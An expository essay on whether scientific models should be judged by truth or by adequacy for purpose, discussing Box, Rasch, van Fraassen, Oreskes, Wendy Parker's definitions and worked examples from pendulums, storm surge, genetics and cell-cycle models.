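# Adequacy for purpose versus truth as the standard for judging scientific models

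## Why would anyone judge a model by something other than truth?

A scientific model is an object, a set of equations or a computer program that people use to stand in for the part of the world they want to learn about, which is called the model's target. Medical researchers test drugs on mice before testing them on patients, and climate scientists run programs that imitate the atmosphere and the oceans. Models almost always differ from their targets, often in ways their makers chose, which makes it hard to say what a good model is. One answer is that a good model is true or accurate. Many scientists and some philosophers prefer to say that a good model does the job someone needs it for, a standard philosophers call adequacy for purpose.

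A pendulum is enough to show the difficulty. The "mathematical pendulum" of elementary physics is a heavy point that swings without friction, in a vacuum, on a string that weighs nothing. Nobody has ever seen one, as the Danish statistician Georg Rasch observed in *All Statistical Models are Wrong!*, a comment he made at a conference in Aarhus in 1973. A deliberate falsehood of this kind, such as the missing friction or the weightless string, is an idealization. With these idealizations in place, and for small swings, the time T that the pendulum takes to swing out and back depends only on the length L of the string and the strength of gravity g:

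T = 2π√(L/g)

Anyone who measures the length and the time can turn the formula round and work out gravity, since g = 4π²L/T².

Representational accuracy means how closely a model matches its target, whatever anyone uses it for. The mathematical pendulum, for example, ignores friction. Suppose that friction shrinks the swing of a real one-metre pendulum to a little over a third of its width in about ten minutes. After an hour the real pendulum has all but stopped, but the model's pendulum still swings as widely as it did at the start. If the drag is proportional to speed, though, friction makes each swing take longer by less than one part in five million. The model's accuracy therefore depends on whether one asks about the width of the swing or its timing.

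### "All models are wrong"

The best-known statement of the idea is the British statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong, but some are useful. He arrived at the wording in stages, which the statistician Rick Wicklin traced in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*, a post on the blog of the software company SAS. In *Aspects of scientific method*, a section of his paper "Science and Statistics", Box (1976) wrote twice that all models are wrong, and a little later that scientists make assumptions they know to be false but believe may be useful. The full sentence was a section heading in a paper he gave at a US Army Research Office conference in April 1978 and published in 1979. His 1987 textbook with Norman Draper also includes it, as "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful." The passage is about fitting a polynomial to an unknown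 curve, which people do without supposing that the curve is really a polynomial.

In 1976 the line was practical and fairly stern advice, though people often quote it as a shrug. Box argued that since no amount of elaboration will make a model correct, a scientist should look for an economical description, and he called "overelaboration and overparameterization" a frequent mark of mediocrity. He also argued that a scientist should worry about what is "importantly wrong", because it makes no sense to fuss over mice when there are tigers about. For someone who only wants the pendulum's timing, friction is a minor concern, but the width of the swing may be an important one. The formula above holds for small swings, and at ten degrees to either side the true period is about 0.2 per cent longer. That error doesn't matter when timing a boiled egg, but a clockmaker who set the length of the string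 by the formula would build a clock that loses nearly three minutes a day.

Rasch made a similar point before Box, and more bluntly, in his 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests: "Models should not be true, but it is important that they are applicable" (quoted in the collection *On Models*, 2019). He added that someone has to investigate whether a model is applicable for any given purpose, and that one accepts a model only on trial. This is closer to adequacy for purpose than Box's slogan, which doesn't specify what a model is useful for.

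The mathematician John von Neumann is a more doubtful forerunner. In *The Mathematician* (1947), he called truth "much too complicated to allow anything but approximations", but only in passing, in a sentence about whether mathematical ideas come from experience. An earlier remark in the essay is more relevant. He thought most theoretical physicists had come to accept that their subject classifies and correlates phenomena and does not explain them. On this view, a theory succeeds if a simple and elegant scheme covers a great many phenomena, including some that nobody had considered when the scheme was devised.

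Not every statistician likes the dictum that all models are wrong. David Cox complained in 1995 that just saying so is unhelpful, because "the very word model implies simplification and idealization". Mayo (2018) takes up his complaint in *More Auditing*, arguing that a set of equations is not by itself true or false, but a claim about it can be, such as the claim that it represents some phenomenon correctly in some respect or to some degree. For example, it may be true that the formula gives the period of a particular pendulum to within one part in a thousand. The statistician Thad Tarpey went further in a 2009 talk, whose abstract Andrew Gelman posted on his blog as *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (2012). Tarpey held that a model is only ever an approximation to an infinitely complex truth, and that a model that approximates it poorly should be called "useless" rather than wrong.

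The complaint seems correct as a point about words, but it does not undermine Box's advice. Even if only claims about a model can be true, a scientist still has to decide which of those claims matter, and it is hard to see how she could do that without some idea of what she wants the model for.

### Truth, empirical adequacy, adequacy for a purpose

Scientific realists hold that science aims at truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes a statement of this view by Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who rejects it, which says that science aims to give us "a literally true story of what the world is like". If the same ideal applies to models, the perfect model is a complete and exact copy of its target. A model of a pendulum would improve with the addition of friction, air drag, the weight and stretch of the string, the sway of the support and eventually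 the rotation of the Earth, but it would still be incomplete. A realist need not judge models this way. She can believe Newton's mechanics, or whatever has replaced it, and treat the frictionless pendulum as a convenient approximation to what she believes. Still, accuracy is attractive as a standard because it is the same for everybody. Whether a model matches its target in every respect does not depend on who uses it or why.

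When a model fits the data imperfectly, it is hard to say how good the fit is overall. Rasch's comment in Aarhus was a reply to the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who had proposed a measure called redundancy, which is roughly the share of the information in a data set that is lost when the model replaces the data. One of the examples was a record of 26,306 throws of twelve dice, made by the zoologist Raphael Weldon in the 1890s. The redundancy was 0.000024, which looks negligible. But Rasch asked what would follow if someone repeated the experiment several times and the deviations always turned up in the same places. A casino that took bets on exactly those results would care. Rasch feared that an overall score would only bring new "horrors of conventional limits", and he wanted statisticians to work out what kind of damage a model does, and how much, when people use it for specified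 purposes.

Van Fraassen's own standard, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), is empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, even if it is false about everything else. In his more exact version, a theory comes with a family of structures in which it holds (van Fraassen calls these "models", a narrower use of the word than the one here), and certain parts of each structure are candidates for representing what people can observe. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable phenomena have the same structure as those parts of at least one member of the family. "Observable" means observable with the unaided senses, so a pendulum's bob counts but a molecule of air does not. The phenomena are all the actual ones, including those that nobody ever observes.

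For the pendulum, this means a model must get every visible position of the bob right for as long as it hangs there, but it can be wrong about the hidden causes. The frictionless model fails because a real pendulum visibly runs down. A model with a friction term might pass even if it wrongly treated air as a continuous fluid.

Van Fraassen's case for believing only what a theory says about observable phenomena rests partly on caution. Believing a theory empirically adequate already goes far beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever measure everything, but believing it true goes further still. Gideon Rosen pointed out that today's evidence does not favour "adequate to all observable phenomena" over "adequate to everything observed so far". Richard Healey objected that scientists happily accept theories they know don't fit some of the phenomena. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia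 of Philosophy, is that acceptance comes in degrees. That may work for theories, but it helps less with models like the pendulum, whose makers deliberately leave out something plainly visible.

On the third view, a model is adequate for a purpose if using it achieves that purpose, or very probably will. Rasch already applied this standard in his account of the pendulum. The frictionless equation works well over a short interval, until the swing begins to shrink. The physicist then adds a term for friction, and the amended equation works for a few days before another systematic deviation appears. He could also correct for air resistance, but the geophysicist Rasch had in mind wanted the strength of gravity to seven decimal places, and the amended equation gave him that, so he stopped. A clockmaker who needs to know how hard a push will keep the pendulum going cannot use the frictionless equation,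 because in it the pendulum needs no push. The same equation, applied to the same pendulum, can therefore be adequate for one user and inadequate for another.

Mayo gives an example from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work on pest control. Neyman wanted to describe how moth larvae spread over a field. He began with the Poisson distribution, the pattern of counts that results when each larva lands independently of the others, but it clearly did not fit the data. Dr Beall, an expert on the larvae, explained that moths lay their eggs in batches and the hatched larvae crawl slowly, so a plot with one larva probably has several from the same batch. Neyman devised a new distribution that allowed for this clustering. He knew that it was also strictly false, and that some questions would need a far more complicated model, but it was good enough for his problem. Judging models by their purpose still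 rules some out. Neyman had to give up the simpler Poisson model because it was wrong about how the larvae spread, which was what he needed to describe.

### Can anyone verify or confirm a model?

These differences matter more when a government relies on a model, as the US government did in planning a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Regulators wanted assurance that models of groundwater and rock were "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody could honestly give that assurance.

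"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" argues that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system, where nothing outside the formalism can affect the result. It gives the example of a person who says she will stay at home if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete, and no one could have listed in advance everything that might stop her staying at home. Groundwater models are open in the same way. A modeller needs to know how easily water passes through the rock throughout the region, but has measurements from only a few places, taken at a much smaller scale than the blocks of the model, which may be metres or kilometres across.

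When the output of such a model disagrees with observation, something is wrong, but it is often unclear what. Agreement is in a way worse, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel unnoticed. Modellers also tune their models by adjusting unknown inputs until the output fits the record. Some hydrologists tuned a model on half of the data and called the comparison with the other half verification, although that comparison nearly always led to further tuning. Oreskes and her co-authors borrowed van Fraassen's term and called the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cited a review of five cases in which people later checked the forecasts of groundwater models. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. That is a small sample from one field, though they expected their argument to hold for many biological, economic and artificial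 intelligence models.

Oreskes and her colleagues were partly concerned about language. A year earlier, in *Ground-water models* (1993), the hydrologists John Bredehoeft and Leonard Konikow had warned that the public hears "validated" as "correct", whatever caveats the modellers attach. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists thought validation essential and others thought it impossible. Oreskes and her colleagues proposed to speak of confirmation instead. A match with observation does not prove a model, but more numerous and varied matches make it more probable that the thinking behind the model is sound.

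The philosopher Wendy Parker, who has done most to develop the adequacy-for-purpose view, thinks even this concedes too much. Confirming a hypothesis means gaining some reason to think it true, but modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false as a description of its target. Correctly predicting a pendulum's swings, however many times, is not evidence that its string weighs nothing. Mayo similarly wonders why anyone would give a model a probability of truth other than zero, and by the ordinary rules of probability, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Parker also worries that people who believe a good fit has confirmed "the model" will tend to trust its other results, including those distorted by its idealizations. A scientist can sensibly test something narrower, such as one doubtful assumption or the hypothesis that the model is adequate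 for a particular purpose.

In 1991, a team at Sandia National Laboratories proposed that a nuclear waste model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in this case showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected in their notes that this assumes the regulations are adequate. The Sandia team also thought it wasteful to test a model in areas that had no bearing on compliance, since it might fail there and be rejected for no good reason. Oreskes and her colleagues granted that this could happen, but they thought that success in varied circumstances supports the ideas built into a model, and that failures help to show where it stops being adequate.

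Which of them was right depends on whether people will use the model only for the job it was tested on. Rasch's geophysicist knew what he wanted, down to the decimal place. A forecaster who publishes for strangers does not know what they will do with the forecast, and a company that trains an AI system on a broad range of material cannot list the tasks people will give it. No one can judge whether a model is adequate for an unknown purpose, which leaves open what should count as a good model in these cases.

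## What does it mean for a model to be adequate for a purpose?

Scientists recommended judging models by their purpose for decades before anyone spelled out what that meant. In 2011, Wendy Parker defined an adequate model in one sentence, as one that suffices for the purposes of interest because it has suitable properties, and not just by accident. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker replaced this with a set of definitions that cover both a single use of a model and its routine use.

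For Parker, a purpose is a goal. Most goals for models concern knowledge, such as predicting how hurricanes develop, finding the source of a contaminant in a river or teaching geography. Even when the stated goal is practical, such as protecting a town from floods, people usually use the model to learn something and then act on it. A goal can also include conditions on how someone reaches it. A forecaster may want to predict tomorrow's rain correctly and for roughly the right reasons. Many goals need to be spelled out before anyone can judge a model by them. For example, two neuroscientists who disagree about what an explanation is may also disagree about whether a model explains how a drug inhibits activity in part of the brain.

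### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Parker defines two notions of adequacy for purpose. Both are stronger than requiring only that some conceivable way of using the model would sometimes achieve the goal. That requirement is too weak to be of much interest, since a coin toss would meet it as a way of forecasting rain. In both definitions, M is the model (or any other tool) and P is the purpose.

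M is adequate for P in an instance I if and only if using M in I achieves P.

A model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of context if and only if using it in that type of context is very likely to achieve the purpose.

An instance is a single use of the model by a particular person, in a particular way, at a particular place and time. A context is a type of use, described by the kind of user, the method and the range of circumstances.

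Parker's main example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. The purpose is to predict whether the surge at certain places on the US coast will exceed a preset hazardous level during a 48-hour forecast period. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure in normal circumstances, such as a working power supply and a climate like today's. The model is adequate in this context if forecasters who use it this way are very likely to predict correctly for those places.

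Suppose that, for one hurricane, the model overestimates the wind but also puts the storm too far out to sea, and the two errors cancel. The forecasters correctly predict a dangerous surge in a certain harbour. The model was adequate in that instance, because using it achieved the purpose. But there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel in the next storm, so this success does not make the model adequate in the context. Parker gives a similar case from climate science, in which a scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often have misled her about the causes of other changes in the climate.

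A reliable model can also fail on a given day. If forecasters using a surge model are right in 19 storms out of 20, and the results are independent, their chance of making no mistakes in 20 storms is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. One missed surge therefore shows that the model was inadequate on that occasion, but it is only weak evidence that the model is inadequate in general.

Parker thinks a model is unlikely to be adequate in a context by luck, unless the context is so narrow that it covers only a few uses. If forecasters succeed with a model in storm after storm, it probably has some property that helps them, perhaps that it represents the physics of storm surge accurately enough. She does not specify how likely success has to be, since that can depend on the stakes, and she leaves open whether the probability is a long-run frequency or some tendency in the set-up itself. The definition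 also covers uses that never happen, so an unused surge model can still be adequate if forecasters who did use it would very probably succeed.

These definitions depend heavily on how carefully the purpose is stated. If the surge exceeds the hazardous level in only one forecast period out of fifty, a program that always printed "no" would be right 98 per cent of the time, which could satisfy the definition as it stands. But a harbour master wants to hear about nearly all the dangerous surges without too many false alarms, and that is a different purpose. Parker acknowledges that she has simplified the example. She notes that real surge forecasts might be probabilistic and that the aim might only be to improve on current forecasts, but how to measure the accuracy of such forecasts is contested.

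Whether a model is adequate also depends on the context considered. For Parker, a model is adequate in practice if it serves its purpose in the context where people actually use it, and adequate in principle if it would do so in an ideal context, with highly competent users, the best method and favourable circumstances. A model can easily be adequate in principle but not in practice.

### Better and worse among adequate models

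Adequacy is all or nothing, but some purposes can be achieved to different degrees. Parker defines fitness for purpose to cover these cases. The evaluator ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable, Pmin, to the most that anyone hopes for, Pmax. A model is fit for the purpose if it is adequate for at least Pmin, and it is fitter if it is also adequate for a higher achievement.

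Parker's example of a purpose is improving Illinois high school students' knowledge of world geography. Suppose the smallest worthwhile gain is five marks on a test. If classes taught with a globe almost always gain at least ten marks, and classes taught with a wall map almost always gain at least six, the globe is fitter for the purpose. Fitness here depends on the gain that classes almost always achieve, not on the average gain. If three in four classes gained thirty marks from a computer game and the fourth gained nothing, the game might have the best average of the three, but it wouldn't even be adequate if three times in four is not "very likely". A school that cared about the average would have to include it in the stated purpose.

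### The problem space

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a model represent its target successfully. Parker thinks a model's relation to its target is only part of what makes it adequate. In her view, the model has to suit the target, user, method, circumstances and goal all at once. She calls these five together a problem space, and an adequate model is a solution to the problem they define.

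A model can be inadequate for a purpose because of its users, the methods used with it, or the circumstances in which it is used. A physical model for teaching may be so sensitive that vibration in the room disrupts it, and the teacher needs either a sturdier model or a quieter room. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complex to give its users the explanation they want. A computer model may contain an idealization that amplifies common errors in estimating the starting conditions from data. Suppose estimates of the starting sea level tend to be ten centimetres too high, and this error doubles by the end of the forecast. The forecast is then off by twenty centimetres, which is too much if the forecasters can tolerate only fifteen. With a method that estimated the starting level to within five centimetres, the same model would be adequate.

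Parker's claim goes beyond the familiar point that a model has to be affordable and fast enough to run as well as accurate. How a model ought to represent its target can also depend on who will use it and how. In the cases of the equations and the idealization, the problem lies in how the model represents its target, but it is a problem only for those users or with that method.

The Dutch government, for example, had to plan for flood protection and fresh water in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century, without knowing how much the climate would change. *Fit for purpose?* (Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues, 2014) describes a model built to help compare "adaptation pathways", sequences of policy actions for reaching stated objectives. An action taken now may limit what the government can do later, so the modellers had to try many sequences in many possible futures, and the programme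 for scoping the decision lasted only five years. They therefore needed a fast model, and chose a simplified one based on the physics of the water system.

Haasnoot and colleagues judged the model by a list of yes-or-no questions that reflected the accuracy they needed. One question was whether the model put the water in an important group of lakes on the correct side of the levels at which serious damage begins, which they checked against observations from past years. An error in the exact level mattered little if it left the water on the correct side. They also valued the model's transparency and how easily it could be changed, because they wanted to explore options with the people affected. They concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking policies, and that a more complex model could supply the detail afterwards.

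Parker treats the study as a good example of her approach, but points out that the team never explained why "yes" to every question on the list was enough. This is a gap, because a model could pass even if the list left out something that matters.

### How judging adequacy differs from judging accuracy

Judging a model's accuracy only requires comparing the model with its target, but someone who judges its adequacy must also know about the users, their method and their circumstances, and may be unsure about any of these. But she can ignore errors that don't matter for the purpose, and she has little need for an overall score of the kind that worried Rasch.

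A model's adequacy, unlike its accuracy, often cannot be judged one part at a time. Suppose a surge model consistently overestimates the effect of the wind by thirty centimetres and underestimates the effect of low air pressure by the same amount, so that its total is right. Correcting only the pressure error would make that part of the model more accurate but every forecast thirty centimetres too high. How much a large error in one part matters depends on the other parts, and sometimes on how people use the output. Weather forecasters routinely correct their models' results for known biases, so a bias in the raw output may do no harm.

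There is usually more than one way to build an adequate model. Parker imagines two scientists who want to know whether a new drug will relieve certain symptoms better than an existing one. One tests it on animals, and the other simulates how the drug's molecules bind to molecules involved in the disease. Both models may be adequate, though they have almost nothing in common. This variety makes test results harder to interpret. If a surge model is an accurate representation, its figures for wind and air pressure should both match the observations closely. If it is merely adequate for predicting the total surge, those figures may match or be wrong in ways that cancel. An evaluator cannot say which to expect until she has a hypothesis about how the model succeeds. Comparing the figures with observations may then show her both whether it succeeds and how.

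The setting of a test also matters when judging adequacy, whereas an accurate model should fit accurate observations wherever and whenever someone checks it. A weather model that is adequate for forecasters who start it from a full set of measurements may do noticeably worse for a team with fewer measurements, even when both forecast the same day's weather. The second team's poor result does not show that the model is inadequate for the first team.

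We can therefore say little in general about what makes a model adequate, except that it must solve the problem at hand. Parker regards it as an open question whether someone could develop a mid-level theory, with useful advice for particular types of purpose, user or method.

### Is the view too narrow, and is it unfair to good models?

Some critics doubt that anyone can show that a model is adequate for the purposes that matter most, as Joel Katzav has argued about climate models. Others may worry that talking about purposes makes it easy to overlook the value of accuracy. Two further objections concern the definitions themselves.

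One objection is that adequacy for purpose may suit applied science but is too narrow for science as a whole, because scientists sometimes just want an accurate description of something and have no further use for it. Parker replies that accurate description is itself a purpose, and she sees no reason to exclude it. She adds that modellers don't have to name a purpose at every step. They can first find out where a model matches its target, and work out later what it is good for.

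The reply may be too easy. If representing the target accurately counts as a purpose, then someone who judges every model by its accuracy already judges them all by their adequacy for a single purpose. The same could be said of any other standard, so someone who likes elegant models could say she judges them by their adequacy for being elegant. Nobody could then disagree with the adequacy-for-purpose view or learn anything from it.

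Accurate description also fits Parker's definitions awkwardly as a purpose, because they concern what people achieve by using a model. A chart of the coast is equally accurate whether a pilot is steering by it or it is lying in a drawer, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the user, the method or the circumstances. These do matter if the purpose is for somebody to obtain an accurate description, which is probably what the scientist wanted. The chart then has to be legible as well as accurate.

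The adequacy-for-purpose view is not trivially true, because it conflicts with the opinion that a model's quality depends only on how accurately and completely it represents its target. If that opinion were correct, a model could not be good in one laboratory and bad in another that studied the same thing, and Parker holds that it can. In a later handbook chapter, also called *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists accurate and comprehensive representation, relevant similarity and fitness for purpose as different conceptions of quality. She notes that the choice among them affects whether an evaluator has to consider anything besides the relation between model and target. But the view does not settle which purposes are worth having, and someone who thinks that science should above all describe the world truly can accept all of Parker's definitions.

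The other objection is that the view counts good models as inadequate when the fault lies with the user or the method. A model may represent its target very well and still be inadequate because the user cannot follow it or because the method introduces errors. Parker replies that a model judged inadequate in that context may still be adequate in others, even for the same purpose. Scientists often want to know whether they will succeed with the model as they use it, with an imperfect method that may be the best they can manage. If they will not, the view does not imply that they should change the model, since they might do better to improve the method or train the user. Parker also points out that, strictly speaking, it is the user who achieves the purpose or fails to, rather than the model.

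This answer seems sufficient. It implies that training forecasters can make an inadequate model adequate without changing its code, just as a ladder that is too short for one painter may be long enough for a taller one. This matters especially to someone who supplies a model to other people, because she cannot call it adequate without saying who will use it and how.

### Costs, risks and other values

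The Dutch team counted speed and transparency in their model's favour, though neither has anything to do with whether its results are true. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether such considerations should affect scientific judgements. They call signs that a claim is true "epistemic values", and considerations such as cost, speed or public safety "non-epistemic values". According to the value-free ideal, only epistemic values should count when scientists assess a hypothesis.

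In 2022 the philosophers Greg Lusk and Kevin Elliott used Parker's framework to recast the dispute over the value-free ideal. They thought both sides should accept that if the only goal of scientific assessment is to evaluate truth, then only epistemic values are relevant to it. Defenders of the ideal believe that truth is the only goal, so they accept that conclusion. Critics reject it, so they have to deny that truth is the only goal and explain what else scientists are assessing. Lusk and Elliott proposed that scientists assess adequacy for purpose, and they extended the idea from models to hypotheses and methods.

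One of Lusk and Elliott's examples comes from Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. He considered the hypothesis, based on a sample, that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that a hypothesis does not specify what people will do with it. A physician considering a polio vaccine for a child and a vet considering it for a monkey may need different degrees of certainty about the same statement, so a scientist who served both might have to accept and reject it at once. Lusk and Elliott avoid this by distinguishing the hypothesis that the claim about the buckles is adequate for making belts that hold up trousers from the hypothesis that it is adequate for making seat belts that hold an adult in a crash. A manufacturer can accept the first and reject the second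 without appearing to contradict itself.

Lusk and Elliott also discuss a quick method of assessing the risks of chemicals, which the state of California tested. It produced slightly more false alarms and missed dangers than the standard method but was vastly faster. Under the standard method, many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while they waited for assessment. Elliott and Daniel McKaughan argued in 2014 that a non-epistemic value such as speed can sometimes take priority over accuracy. Lusk and Elliott instead treat speed as one of the requirements for adequacy, so they don't need to rank it above accuracy. If the purpose is effective regulation, a method is adequate only if it is accurate enough, fast enough and predictable enough for the companies concerned. An extremely accurate method that treated every chemical as a special case would be inadequate because it would be slow and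 unpredictable. If both the quick and standard methods meet the minimum requirements, regulators can compare their fitness for the purpose.

Critics of such proposals most fear wishful thinking, in which a scientist believes something because it would be convenient or good if it were true. Daniel Steel, in criticising Elliott and McKaughan, seems to have had in mind scientists who fudge data or rig experiments for a worthy cause. Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal partly to protect democratic institutions and personal autonomy. Lusk and Elliott agree that wanting something to be true is not evidence for it. In their scheme, values help to determine what a method has to achieve, but whether it achieves this is a question of fact, so caring about public health does not change how many poisons the quick method detects.

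That answers the charge of wishful thinking, but not every worry about values. People will disagree about what "effective regulation" means, as Lusk and Elliott acknowledge, and a chemical company and a parents' group may want very different things written into the purpose. Critics of the value-free ideal could also say that Rudner's argument applies again to claims of adequacy. Lusk and Elliott suggest that building the stakes into the standard for "very likely" might deal with this, though they leave the matter open. That would probably not be enough. Suppose that regulators require a method to succeed 95 per cent of the time, and it succeeds in twenty trials out of twenty. A method that succeeds only 90 per cent of the time has about one chance in eight of doing the same. Somebody still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, which depends on what happens if the method is not good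 enough. Parker herself says that evaluators should take more care when wrongly accepting a model could do serious harm.

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the standard to data. They argued that data are also representations, produced by a process of inquiry, and that scientists should evaluate them by their adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objected that this may not work when the people who produce data are separate from the people who use them. Her example is microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of genetic data from communities of microbes. In Parker's terms, a scientist who produces data for strangers may know the target but not the user, the method or the goal, so she cannot say whether her data are adequate.

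## Can a false model serve better than a truer one, and does its success still rest on truth?

Parker's definitions allow a false model to be adequate, but they leave open whether its falsehoods ever help. Perhaps scientists merely tolerate them and would always do better with a truer model if they could get one. Many philosophers who write about models think falsehoods sometimes help, but they disagree about why, and in particular about whether a false model succeeds only because it is true about what matters for its purpose.

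### How falsehoods help

A false assumption can remove a known cause from a model so that the effects of other causes are easier to see. The Hardy–Weinberg model in population genetics assumes no mutation, migration or natural selection, random mating, and an infinitely large population. Under these assumptions, the share of each variant of a gene never changes. In a finite population, the shares drift by chance because some individuals leave more offspring than others. If a variant has a share p in a population of N individuals, the typical change in one generation is √(p(1 − p)/2N). For a variant with a share of one half, that is five percentage points in a population of 50, half a point in a population of 5,000, and zero in an infinite one. The philosopher Catherine Elgin explains in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) that a biologist studying the non-random causes needs a model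 in which chance makes no difference.

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market assumes that sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Suppose the cars are worth anything from nothing to £10,000, evenly spread. Buyers will pay only the average value, £5,000. The owners of the better cars then keep them, the average of the rest falls to £2,500, and so on until nobody sells. In reality, people do buy used cars, partly because dealers care about their reputations. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that the model is useful because it leaves out factors like reputation. It shows what unequal information would do on its own, and so helps to explain why a market works well once a government has forced sellers to disclose what they know.

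Falsehoods can also make a model simple enough to follow. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, with R a constant. It treats the molecules as points that do not attract each other. The virial equation corrects for the forces between molecules with a series of extra terms, and a physicist can make it as precise as she likes by including more of them. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the ideal law gets the volume wrong by about 0.5%, but at twenty times that pressure the error is more than 10%. Elgin argues that the extra terms get in the way where they make no difference. Someone who includes them implies that they matter, so a student who wants to know why a balloon shrinks in the cold may look for the explanation in them.

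Errors can also cancel. Elgin gives the example of economists who treat car buyers as perfectly rational. No buyer is, but the model works if their departures from rationality cancel out in the total. Suppose each of 10,000 buyers misjudges the value of a car by about £2,000, with independent errors that are equally likely in either direction. When overestimates are offset against underestimates, the average error will be about £20. But if the same misleading advertisement leads them all to overvalue the car by £500, the average error is £500, however many buyers there are.

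In the storm surge model of the previous section, the errors that cancel are in the model itself. Suppose it makes the effect of the wind a fifth too large and the effect of low air pressure half as large as it should be. In a typical storm on this coast, the wind raises the sea by 1.5 metres and the low pressure raises it by 0.6. The model gives 1.8 and 0.3, so its total of 2.1 metres is correct. The errors cancel whenever the wind's effect is two and a half times that of the pressure. In a storm with unusually low pressure, each cause might raise the sea by one metre. The true surge would then be 2.0 metres, but the model would predict 1.7. If the danger level were 1.9 metres, the forecasters would not issue a warning. This model is a good test for any theory of why false models work, because such a theory should explain what the model is right about and whether its users could know when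 the errors will stop cancelling.

### When more detail explains less

Whole-cell simulations of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* (2012) and of a cell with a minimal genome (2026) follow individual kinds of molecule through a complete cell cycle. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) argue that such simulations may describe and predict well without yet explaining much. They adopt Parker's view of adequacy and illustrate their argument with two models of the dividing cells of a frog embryo.

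In these cells a protein complex called cyclin B–Cdk1 builds up and pushes the cell into division. Its activity sets off machinery that breaks down cyclin B, the cell returns to its resting state, and the cycle starts again. A switch with two stable states makes the cell flip from one to the other rather than change gradually. The detailed model represents the chemical reactions that make up the switch. It has five variables and 13 free parameters, which modellers have to estimate from data. The reduced model replaces most of those reactions with a single S-shaped curve, measured in experiments, that shows how the breakdown machinery responds to cyclin B–Cdk1. It has two variables and three free parameters, and it produces much the same oscillations.

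Gelens and colleagues then asked which rates of making and breaking down cyclin B would give a cycle of between 39 and 41 minutes. They tried 5,000 random settings of the detailed model's internal parameters and found that a broad range of rates worked, because a change in one place can compensate for a change in another. The detailed model's success in reproducing the 40-minute cycle is therefore weak evidence about the actual rates. The measured curve in the reduced model leaves much less room for such compensation. The reduced model also makes it easier to see why the cell cycle oscillates, since a switch is enough if the cell keeps making cyclin B and the switch controls its breakdown. But the reduced model takes the curve as given, so it cannot explain why the switch has two stable states. The detailed model is better for that question.

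The trouble with whole-cell models is their thousands of uncertain parameters, not size alone. Many of these parameters are borrowed from related organisms or from experiments in other conditions. Some simulations of the cell's internal skeleton contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins, but they follow only a few rules, and researchers can often measure the parameters separately. In many biological models, a few combinations of parameters determine the predictions, and the rest can vary enormously with little effect. This makes forecasting easier, since nobody has to measure every parameter, but it also makes a correct forecast weak evidence that the model's mechanism is the one in the cell. Gelens and colleagues object that too few people have analyzed whole-cell models to see why they behave as they do, not that the models are incapable of explaining anything.

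The frog example shows that a less detailed model can explain more, but it is weaker evidence that a false model can serve better than a truer one. The reduced model mostly leaves details out and replaces them with a measurement. Someone who thinks that models succeed by being true in the right respects could reasonably cite the example as support.

### How much data would expose the model?

Enough data will usually show that a false model is false. The statistician Joseph Berkson remarked in 1938 that with some 200,000 observations of almost any physical quantity, a standard test would reject the normal distribution (the bell curve). A rejection therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the quality of the model. Lindsay and Liu's *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2009) uses this dependence on sample size to measure a model's quality. Its "model credibility index" is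 roughly the largest sample size at which data from the model and data from the world are nearly indistinguishable. More exactly, given a test that would reject a true model 5 per cent of the time, the index is the sample size at which the test rejects the model in question half the time, so a true model has an infinite index.

Lindsay and Liu tried this on the blood pressures of 1,239 women. A normal curve fitted the data well except at the extremes, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test firmly rejected it. This test finds the largest gap between the share of people who fall below any given value and the share the model predicts. Lindsay and Liu then drew many random samples of different sizes from the data and tested each one. The test rejected the normal curve 13 per cent of the time with samples of 100, half the time with samples of 315, and 90 per cent of the time with samples of 695. Their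 index is the sample size at which the test rejects the model half the time, here 315. Chance gaps shrink with the square root of the sample size, so rejecting a model that is twice as close to the truth can take about four times as much data.

The result depends on the test. Two other common tests gave 220 and 240, and lowering the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's significance level from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raised its figure to 600. The tests also detect different faults. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more sensitive to the middle of a distribution than to its extremes, where the normal curve fitted these women worst. A doctor looking for dangerously high blood pressure would need a test that is sensitive to extremes. A test can also detect a fault that hardly anyone cares about. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject a normal curve for the heights of 2,603 women recorded to a tenth of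 a centimetre, but it rejected one after Lindsay and Liu rounded the same heights to whole centimetres.

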